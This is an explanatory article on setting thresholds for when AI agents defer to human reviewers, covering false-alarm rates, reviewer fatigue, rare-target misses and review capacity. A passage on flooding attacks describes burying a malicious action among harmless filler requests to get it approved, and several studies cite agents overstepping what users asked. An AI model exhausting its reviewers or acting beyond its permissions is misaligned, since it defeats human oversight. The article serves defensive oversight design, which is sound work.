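# Designing deference triggers when human attention is limited

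## What a deference trigger is and how a true alarm gets lost

A deference trigger is the rule for when an automated system stops and hands a case to a person. For example, an AI agent that writes and runs code may pause for approval before it deletes files or deploys to a live server. If the trigger fires too rarely, dangerous actions run without review. But people can look carefully at only so many cases, and if it fires too often, reviewers learn to approve without reading. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats the oversight of AI agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention, in which the designer weighs the burden of an interruption against the risk of letting the agent carry on alone.

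### A threshold on a score

Most triggers compare a score with a threshold. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) built a robot that hands control to a human supervisor when either of two scores gets too high. The first score is novelty, which they measured by training several versions of the robot's control policy on different samples of human demonstrations and comparing the actions each version proposed. Wide divergence suggests that the demonstrations never covered the situation. The second score is risk, roughly one minus the robot's estimated chance of completing the task from where it is. Novelty alone would miss familiar situations that leave little room for error, such as placing an object on a crowded shelf. The supervisor chooses an intervention budget, say 1% of time steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold so that 1% of the situations the robot has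 already met score above it.

Triggers for software agents work in much the same way. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a system in which a guard program scores each proposed action's risk from 0 to 100, allows actions that score below the threshold, and sends the rest to a person.

A true alarm is a deferred case that needed a person's decision, and a false alarm is one that did not. The attention budget is the number of cases reviewers can examine carefully in a given period. The catch rate is the share of dangerous cases that reviewers stop, counting only the cases they are shown.

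These definitions rely on agreement about which cases need a person, and people may not agree. Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions in three roles, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Language models playing roles are a rough stand-in for people, but a designer cannot measure a catch rate without first settling what counts as dangerous. For industrial alarms, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator time to carry it out. By that standard, a trigger should not fire when the reviewer could do nothing useful.

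The designer must also choose a safe default, which is what the system does with a deferred case until a person answers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. When an automated check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops and asks the user, or the process terminates if no user can be asked. With this default, an unread alarm delays the work, whereas a default of going ahead would treat the lack of an answer as approval.

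### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 20 are dangerous. A detector gives each action a risk score. The scores of harmless actions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of dangerous actions follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2.5. Reviewers can examine 120 cases carefully each day, and up to that limit they catch 90% of the dangerous ones they see. These numbers are invented, but they describe a good detector. A randomly chosen dangerous action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 96% of the time.

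A threshold of 2.3 just about fills the budget. About 1.07% of harmless actions score above it, which is 107 a day, along with 57.9% of the dangerous ones, or 11.6 a day. So the reviewers get 119 alarms, and roughly nine in ten are false. Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of an alarm given danger into the chance of danger given an alarm, gives the same answer:

P(danger | alarm) = P(danger) × P(alarm | danger) ÷ P(alarm)

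= (0.002 × 0.579) ÷ (0.002 × 0.579 + 0.998 × 0.0107) ≈ 0.098

The detector is 54 times as likely to flag a dangerous action as a harmless one. But harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones 499 to 1, so about 90% of the actions it flags are harmless.

The classic statement of this argument is a computer security paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999). It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they neglect how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records.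 Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of the alarms would be real.

Axelsson also conjectured in 1999 that a security officer with time to investigate every alarm could still learn to ignore them, because so few turn out to matter. The journal version published a year later, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, acknowledges that nobody had tested this experimentally for intrusion detection. It relies instead on research in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. If that carries over, a 90% catch rate is an optimistic assumption for reviewers when nine in ten alarms are false, even if they have time to check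 them all.

Error rates from a deployed detector support the same conclusion. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its coding agent and misses on a separate set of 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted. A fast first filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the bad ones. Adding a slower second check on whatever the filter flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If 20 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the first filter alone would raise about 867 alarms, 2% of them true. The two stages together would raise about 57, 29% of them true. The second check would greatly reduce false alarms, but most alarms would still be false and the share of dangerous actions missed would more than double, though the miss rates come from a small sample.

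### Two ways to lose a true alarm

A dangerous action can get past this kind of oversight in two ways. The system may never show it to a reviewer, because its score falls below the threshold or a later filter removes it from the queue. Or a reviewer may see it and approve it, because they are tired or have stopped believing the alarms. An approval leaves a record of who made it and when, but finding an action that no reviewer saw requires sampling the cases that the system let through.

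Both losses fit into one product:

chance of stopping a dangerous action = chance that it reaches a person × catch rate

With the threshold at 2.3, 57.9% of dangerous actions reach reviewers, who stop 90% of those, or about 52% of all dangerous actions. Of the 20 dangerous actions each day, reviewers stop 10.4 and approve 1.2, and the other 8.4 never reach them.

Lowering the threshold would reduce suppression, which accounts for most of the loss, but it would also make reviewers less likely to stop the cases that reach them, because the catch rate falls as the trigger fires more often. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan compares a guard that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second guard's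 reviewer may be clicking "approve" by habit when the dangerous action arrives, even though most people would call that guard safer.

The following table shows how far the catch rate could fall, at each threshold, before the company ended up worse off than at 2.3.

| Threshold | Alarms a day | Dangerous actions shown (of 20) | Share of alarms that are true | Catch rate needed to stop 10.4 a day |
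|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 119 | 11.6 | 9.8% | 90% |
| 2.0 | 241 | 13.8 | 5.7% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 684 | 16.8 | 2.5% | 62% |
| 1.0 | 1,602 | 18.7 | 1.2% | 56% |

Lowering the threshold from 2.3 to 1.5 puts about five more dangerous actions a day in front of reviewers, along with 565 more alarms. This helps only if the catch rate stays above 62% when the number of alarms is nearly six times the attention budget. If reviewers instead read 120 of the 684 alarms carefully, in no particular order, and approve the rest unread, they would stop fewer than three dangerous actions a day. A safe default that held unread cases would keep the other dangerous actions flagged that day from running, but it would also hold about 550 harmless ones, and someone would soon be under pressure to clear the queue.

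Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automated alarm and its human operator as a single detection system. Designers usually tune the alarm for the best balance of detections and false alarms on its own, but the paper showed that this setting is not the best one for the pair, because the operator's workload changes how they respond. In the model, the errors of the machine and the person are also partly correlated. This makes low thresholds less useful, because the dangerous actions a lower threshold adds are the ones that looked least dangerous to the detector, and they may well look harmless to the reviewer too.

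*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, a 2007 study of pilots by Wickens and Colcombe, attributes designers' low alarm thresholds to the usual assumption that a miss is worse than a false alarm. It also distinguishes compliance, which is how readily a person acts when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is how far they trust its silence. False alarms erode compliance (the "cry-wolf" effect), and misses erode reliance. A pilot who stops trusting the silence can still check the traffic display for conflicts, but someone who reviews only the actions an agent defers has no such display, so an alarm the system suppresses is usually lost permanently.

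### Accidental fatigue and flooding attacks

Many false alarms can lower reviewers' catch rate, an effect generally called induced desensitization. It can be deliberate, but it often happens by accident. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents work faster than people can check them. Repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny until people review by reflex, and this can happen unnoticed long before any specific failure gets through.

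An accidental flood can also do damage within hours by leaving people no time to think. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm flood as more alarms than an operator can effectively manage, such as more than ten in ten minutes. In July 1994, lightning upset the process at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, alarms then came every two or three seconds for hours, and two operators faced 275 of them in the last 11 minutes before an explosion. For each operator, that is about twelve times the rate in IChemE's example. During the flood, several operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled and caused the explosion.

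In a flooding attack, someone deliberately causes false alarms to use up or dull reviewers' attention, and hides the harmful action among those alarms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue in the people who oversee AI agents. An attacker can also exploit fatigue that already exists. Axelsson traces to 1948 the advice that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

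For a designer, accidental and deliberate false alarms differ mostly in timing. When false alarms are accidental, dangerous actions arrive whether the catch rate is high or low, so the average catch rate is a fair guide to how many get through. An attacker can wait until the catch rate is at its lowest, or lower it first, so the average is a poor guide to the attacker's chances. In Turan's simulation, when the trigger deferred most routine actions, 50 harmless filler actions were enough to get a malicious one approved 40% of the time.

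### Four ways to spend fewer reviews

Designers have four main methods for keeping alarms within the attention budget, and any of them can suppress a true alarm. Capacity-limited deferral reserves reviews for the cases where they should prevent the most harm, as in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026). It can also become more selective as the queue grows, as in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026). An alarm cap limits how many alarms reviewers may receive in a given period and needs a rule for the cases left over. Grouping merges related alerts so a reviewer can settle them with one decision. Automated screening puts a second check, the pre-screener, between the trigger and the reviewer to clear some alarms and pass on the rest.

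## How reviewers' detection falls as alarms accumulate

The example of 10,000 daily actions assumed a 90% catch rate. In the largest direct test of people reviewing an AI agent's actions, which Anthropic reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. At that rate, the reviewers in the example would stop fewer than two dangerous actions a day instead of 10.4.

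### A test with 1,053 people

A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its classifier, the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode.

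The published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands, and also giving every tester a veto would have raised that to 89.6%. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot. Sorkin and Woods's assumption that human and machine errors are correlated seems to hold here.

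The testers' detection rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% to about 5% as sessions went on, while the classifier's stayed flat. Testers were already missing about five in six dangerous commands before many prompts had accumulated, so fatigue from the session cannot explain most of their misses.

Even the drop is hard to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, or how many testers were in each group. Suppose half the testers read prompts carefully and catch 30% of dangerous commands, while the other half click through and catch 5%. Early on, the average would be 17.5%. If mostly fast clickers reached 50 prompts, the average would fall towards 5% without anyone becoming less attentive. Randomly assigning the position of the swap, and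 counting testers who never reached it, would show whether testers became less attentive.

The testers also had little at stake, because they were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, so the results could be biased in either direction. The testers' expertise is also unclear, because the article calls them professional testers while the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them developers. Expertise matters here because someone who cannot read shell commands has little chance of spotting a bad one.

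Anthropic sells the automated alternative, and it published these results while announcing that auto mode would become the default. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, or how many the classifier blocked in the same sessions. Those numbers matter because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught 100%. The classifier missed 11% of the study's commands, compared with 17% in Anthropic's earlier and much smaller test on real actions, so the study's commands may have been relatively easy for it. The gap of 800 to 6 is far too big to be chance, but it is less certain how much of it would remain in ordinary work, with commands that someone else had chosen.

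Anthropic offers some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety pipeline had already flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended partly on the work they were doing.

A smaller independent experiment found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Their session was short, the prompts named the data, recipient or amount involved in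 plain language, and more than a third of the prompts involved a bad action. Any of these conditions could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers.

The two studies also measured different things. Of those 34 participants, 30 let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and it would be harsh to call that a lapse on their part. Turan's three simulated reviewers also often disagreed with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

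### What approval and override rates can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting a task. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. We can't infer from the approval rate how often reviewers catch dangerous prompts without knowing which prompts were dangerous. If 0.2% were dangerous, for example, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.8% of all prompts.

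The contrast with plans is more suggestive because it shows that users do push back on some things. But they may reject a plan for reasons that have little to do with danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. The first two problems are easier to notice in a plan than in a prompt to run one command.

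The survey supports the idea that people who are careful about one task can be careless about another. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for agent use. These are self-reports, so they reflect how developers think they behave, but few people have a reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

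The 97% also leaves out everyone who is no longer asked. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point used a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A trigger that learned from fatigued approvals would stop asking about the actions that reviewers had been approving without reading.

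Hospitals have kept similar statistics for much longer. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn of an interaction or allergy, and the doctor can override the warning. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates between 49% and 96% for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in 2026, cites rates above 90% and argues that false alerts can turn overriding into a habit. But the first review also describes a medical centre whose software produced 48 alerts per admission, of which 92% were clinically insignificant, so even a doctor who judged every alert correctly would have overridden about that share.

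More specific alerts can do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts issued between 2020 and 2024, which warned that a patient's genes might make it harder to clear a common type of painkiller from the body. Clinicians overrode 37% of them. They overrode 60% when the patient's record showed earlier use of such a drug and 4% when it didn't. They also overrode fewer alerts for patients with the more serious genetic result. Clinicians clicking through by reflex would not have produced this pattern, though it doesn't prove that the overrides were right.

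### Four reasons to miss a true alarm

Reviewers can miss a true alarm because they are tired, because they have seen enough false alarms to distrust the trigger, because dangerous cases are so rare that they don't expect one, or because the prompt gives them too little information. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a designer who misidentifies the cause may waste effort.

| Cause | Experiment that would isolate it | Remedy to try |
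|---|---|---|
| Tiredness from volume | Change the number of alarms and keep the share that are true fixed | Fewer reviews per person, with breaks |
| Learned distrust | Change the share that are true and record whether reviewers open each case | A more accurate trigger, and a quick way to check an alarm |
| Rarity | Change how often dangerous cases appear and record whether reviewers who look still miss them | More dangerous cases among those that reviewers see |
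| Thin prompts | Show the same action with more or less information | Describe what the action would do |

Anthropic's experiment cannot separate the first three explanations, because by the fiftieth prompt a tester was more tired, had seen dozens of routine requests and had good reason to expect another. Prompts that give too little information could help explain why testers caught only 17% early on, but could not by themselves explain the fall to 5%, because a cryptic command is just as cryptic at the start of a session as at the end.

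### Tiredness from volume

Alarm volume is the most familiar explanation for falling detection, but little experimental evidence isolates its effect. The 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospital nurses by Slight and colleagues. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. But the study compared different nurses at one point in time and relied partly on their own reports. Wards with more alerts may also have sicker patients, busier staff or worse alerts.

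Yan's experiment is a useful check because it varied the number of prompts. In one group, a language model cleared 8 of the 18 actions, which left ten prompts, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants were no more careful than the group that saw all 18 prompts, although they had fewer prompts and a far higher share of them were bad. They approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the other group. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts each. They approved 67% of the overreach that reached them, but this comparison is less clean because their own rules affected which actions they saw.

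Sessions in this experiment lasted about 11 minutes, which gave participants little time to tire, so the results don't rule out fatigue over a working day. They do count against the assumption that showing people fewer prompts will automatically make them read the ones that remain. No comparable experiment has measured how the catch rate changes with the number of agent actions reviewed, so researchers who simulate reviewer fatigue have to assume the shape of that curve.

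### Distrust learned from false alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect by threatening people with an electric shock. He gave them a series of warnings before the shock was due and three minutes to protect themselves, and he measured their fear and protective behaviour. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. This matters for alarms in general because someone who has learned to discount the first signal may never look at the evidence.

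Later experiments measured how far people discount alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

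Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell which alarms are true. If a quarter of alarms are true and a person answers a random quarter of them, they make the right choice 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and answering every alarm would catch every true one. The better of those two depends on the costs. If a fraction *p* of alarms are true, answering all of them pays off when

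benefit of answering a true alarm ÷ cost of answering a false one > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

In the example, *p* is 0.098, so reviewers with no other information should act on every alarm if stopping one dangerous action is worth more than about nine needless interruptions. If they instead matched their response rate to *p*, they would stop only about one of the 11.6 dangerous actions that reach them each day.

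False alarms have less effect on people who can check an alarm before responding, as reviewers of agent actions usually can. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which 256 people did a quality control task with help from an alarm, alongside other work. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants had no way to check an alarm and half or fewer were true, most of them left a significant number unanswered. When they could check the underlying data, the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically. This benefit remained when checking took more work, but giving participants a concurrent task did affect it. A developer who gets a permission prompt in the middle of other work is much like a participant with a concurrent task.

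Small differences in reliability can matter too. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reported an experiment on whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Advice to salt was wrong 64% of the time for one group and 68% of the time for another. The second group trusted the advice less and followed it less often, though the researchers called the effect moderate. A designer should therefore expect some benefit from fewer false alarms, but should not count on a small improvement in the trigger to produce a dramatic recovery in trust or compliance.

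These experiments do not fully separate the effects of distrust from those of rarity. Manzey and colleagues varied the share of true alarms by making real faults more or less common, so when participants had more reason to doubt an alarm, they also had fewer faults to find. The distinction matters in practice because a reviewer who distrusts the trigger may dismiss an alarm without opening it, whereas one affected by rarity can open it, look at the dangerous command and still miss it.

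### Dangerous cases that are too rare to expect

In a visual search experiment, where participants do look, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied only how often a target appeared in the images. Participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Motivated searchers showed a smaller effect in that paper's own experiments, which is another reason to wonder how Anthropic's testers would have done if they had had something to lose.

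Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 together in a special session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in routine work than in the special session. Because the cases were the same, the difference can't be explained by some cancers being harder to see. Tiredness or distraction could still have contributed, because a day in the clinic differs from a special session in more than the number of cancers.

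Reviewers may also miss a kind of danger because that particular kind is rare, even if danger in general is not. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A trigger helps by raising the share of dangerous actions, in the example from 0.2% of all actions to 9.8% of alarms. But if one dangerous action in twenty were a password leak, leaks would still make up only about 0.5% of alarms, or one every two days across the whole team. Reviewers used to seeing dangerous deletions might not be looking for leaks.

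Researchers still dispute why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. Each person did 1,420 searches, with a T in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether their minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The researchers concluded that rarity probably makes minds wander and also has some direct effect. If so, rare dangers and long sessions may both cause misses partly through mind wandering, and keeping people engaged could help with both.

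Reviewers do not always miss more targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that, in a fairly easy task, even novices were no more likely to miss lesions when they were rare. Making dangerous actions obvious may therefore help reviewers catch them even when they are rare, as well as reduce confusion.

### Prompts that tell the reviewer too little

Many permission prompts show a command without explaining what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had allowed actions without any prompt, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. The counts include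 only problems that people reported, so they don't measure how often an uninformative prompt leads to harm.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of information. Its 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, but readily noticed the visible failures. The same people did both, so differences in general carefulness cannot explain the result. Participants who missed silent defects were often still checking, but their checks were too generic to reveal the problem, or they misread the evidence. However, the experiment concerned finished code, whereas people answering a permission prompt must judge an action that has not happened yet.

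A diff gives a reviewer something concrete by listing the lines of code that an agent has added or removed. Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who inspected diffs were less likely to wave through four kinds of action, including destructive commands and the reading of secrets. This may simply be because careful people are more likely both to inspect diffs and to question risky actions. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a more direct remedy called Caper, which runs each shell command in an isolated copy of the system and judges it by its effects there. If a human reviewer were shown those effects, they might see "deletes 340 files outside the project" instead of "python3 setup.py", which would make the command much easier to refuse.

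### Whether catch rates recover

Anthropic tested each person once, so its study cannot show whether a tester whose detection rate had fallen to 5% would return to 17% after a break. Yan's participants also did a single session. The best evidence on recovery comes from visual search, where many obvious remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate their tendency to miss rare targets, and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not reduce it. The first result is discouraging for designers who hope to stop reflex approvals by delaying the "approve" button.

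In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with a known target, and telling the students afterwards where it was, improved their detection of the real targets without affecting false alarms, which stayed below 2.2%. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that when Wolfe's group inserted bursts of frequent targets, detection and false alarms both increased.

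The benefit was also narrow. When Becker and colleagues asked people to search for both a T and an O, detection of each letter improved more the more often it appeared among the added targets. Seeded test alarms, which are known dangerous cases placed harmlessly among real ones, might therefore help reviewers catch file deletions but do little for data leaks if most of the test alarms are deletions. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

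Evidence from hospitals gives some reason for optimism about distrust. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and redesigned it with stricter criteria. Alerts fell by 75% and clinicians accepted them more readily. Trust may have recovered, but the remaining alerts were presumably better, so acceptance would have risen even if clinicians were no more attentive. Override rates also don't always rise with exposure. Clinicians overrode 40% of the genetics-based painkiller alerts in both 2020 and 2024, and slightly less in between. But there were only a few hundred of these alerts a year, so few clinicians can have seen enough of them to grow tired of them.

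A visible mistake can also bring attention back. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people before their experiment, and one described being "snapped" out of inattention when an AI cited an article that did not exist. The researchers could not tell whether this renewed attention lasts beyond the immediate failure.

Rest and better alarms may not reverse some declines in detection. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI agents weakens the knowledge and critical thinking that reviewers need to recognise a bad action. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation. But if they are right, a rested reviewer who trusts the trigger and reads every prompt could still approve a dangerous command after months away from the underlying work. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations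 rotate reviewers and make sure they keep their skills in the field they oversee.

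## Working out how many alarms people can review

The example company's budget of 120 careful reviews a day comes from a short calculation. It has two reviewers with five usable hours each, and a careful review takes five minutes on average:

attention budget = reviewers × usable minutes a day ÷ minutes per careful review = 2 × 300 ÷ 5 = 120

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are easy to get wrong, usually in the direction that makes the budget too large.

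### Measuring the inputs

Review time should include any follow-up work. Suppose a reviewer needs four minutes to clear a harmless action but 14 to deal with a dangerous one, because they must also warn the agent's owner and check what else the agent has done. With the threshold at 2.3, 9.8% of alarms are true, so the average review takes 0.902 × 4 + 0.098 × 14, or about five minutes. If a better trigger made half the alarms true, the average would rise to nine minutes, and the same two people could review only about 67 cases a day. Their work would be more useful, but 120 cases a day would overload them.

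Logs of how long reviewers currently spend on each case are a poor guide if they already approve by reflex. Someone who clicks "approve" after ten seconds appears able to review 1,800 cases in five hours. It is safer to test reviewers on cases with known answers and use the times of reviewers who catch most of the dangerous cases.

Usable hours are the hours left in the working day after breaks, meetings, handovers and other duties. Five hours out of eight is an assumption, and the right figure may well be lower for work this monotonous.

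The calculation shows only that reviewers have time to be careful, so the last step is to measure whether they are. A company could randomly vary how many cases each reviewer gets a day, say 30, 60 or 90, and mix in test alarms. It would need about 200 test alarms at each workload to reliably tell a 90% catch rate from an 80% one. If reviewers caught 90% at 40 cases a day but only 70% at 60, the budget for two people would be closer to 80 cases a day than 120, even if they had time for more. If they did badly even on the lightest days, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, a smaller budget probably wouldn't help.

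### Why reviewers need spare time

A company that plans to use all 120 reviews every day will soon have a backlog, because alarms arrive unevenly and reviewers can't save idle minutes from a quiet hour for a busy one.

The simplest queueing model has one reviewer who takes cases in order. Cases arrive at random, and review times vary widely around an average of *s*. Utilization, *u*, is the share of the reviewer's usable time that the cases take up. A new case has to wait for the cases ahead of it and then for its own review, so if there are *L* cases ahead on average, the average time from alarm to decision is

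*T* = (*L* + 1) × *s*

A half-finished review counts as a whole one here, because in this model a review that has already run for some time is likely to be a long one. The average number of cases in the system also equals the rate at which they arrive, *r*, multiplied by the time each one stays, so *L* = *rT*. Substituting this gives *T* = *s* + *rsT*. Since *rs* is the utilization,

*T* = *s* ÷ (1 − *u*)

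The table below gives the delays for five-minute reviews. The last column uses the equivalent formula for two reviewers who share a queue, *s* ÷ (1 − *u*²).

| Utilization | Average time to a decision, one reviewer | Average time to a decision, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 95% | 100 minutes | 51 minutes |

Raising one reviewer's utilization from 80% to 95% gets 19% more work done but quadruples the average time to finish a case, including the wait. This is a long-run average, and at 95% a queue that started empty would take many days to reach it. Real review times may also vary less than the model assumes. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average wait for a single reviewer would be half as long, but it would still rise steeply as utilization approached 100%.

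The threshold of 2.3 produces 119 alarms a day, which is 99% of the budget. In the long run, the average alarm would wait about five hours of reviewing time, a full day's worth, for a decision. Reviewers could still stop 10.4 dangerous actions a day, but only if the system held every case until they reached it and they never hurried to catch up.

Raising the threshold to 2.4 would cut alarms to 93 a day, or 77% of the budget, and the average time to a decision to about 12 minutes. Reviewers would see 10.8 dangerous actions a day instead of 11.6, and at a 90% catch rate they would stop 9.7 instead of 10.4. However, the lower threshold is better only if reviewers still catch more than 84% of the dangerous actions they see despite the backlog. The spare time also absorbs ordinary variation in the number of alarms. If alarms arrive independently, a trigger that averages 119 a day will exceed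 120 on more than two days in five, while one that averages 93 will exceed it less than once in a working year.

A daily total also leaves out when reviewers are at work. If agents run all night and both reviewers work the same eight hours, about 79 of the 119 alarms will be waiting for them in the morning, and clearing those will take more than three of their five usable hours. Staggering the reviewers' hours would shorten the longest waits. For cases that can't wait until morning, the company needs either night cover or a default that is safe to leave in place overnight.

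### Limits in other fields

Google's *Being On-Call* limits the engineers who respond to service failures to two incidents per 12-hour shift, because an incident takes an average of six hours, including finding the cause, fixing it and writing it up. Two incidents would fill the shift, but Google is not planning for full use, because two is the maximum and it expects the median to be zero. If incidents arrive at random, a median of zero implies an average below 0.7 per shift. Incidents would then take up at most 35% of an engineer's time, and more than two would arrive in at most about one shift in 30.

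The companion chapter, Google's *On-Call*, describes a hypothetical team with a limit of two incidents per shift that regularly received five. At six hours each, five incidents would take 30 hours. The engineers kept responding to pages, but they only had time to contain the immediate problems and rarely fixed the causes. A designer who monitored only response times could easily miss this overload. Google also warns that engineers who rarely go on call lose touch with the systems, so it recommends keeping teams small enough for everyone to be on call at least once or twice a quarter.

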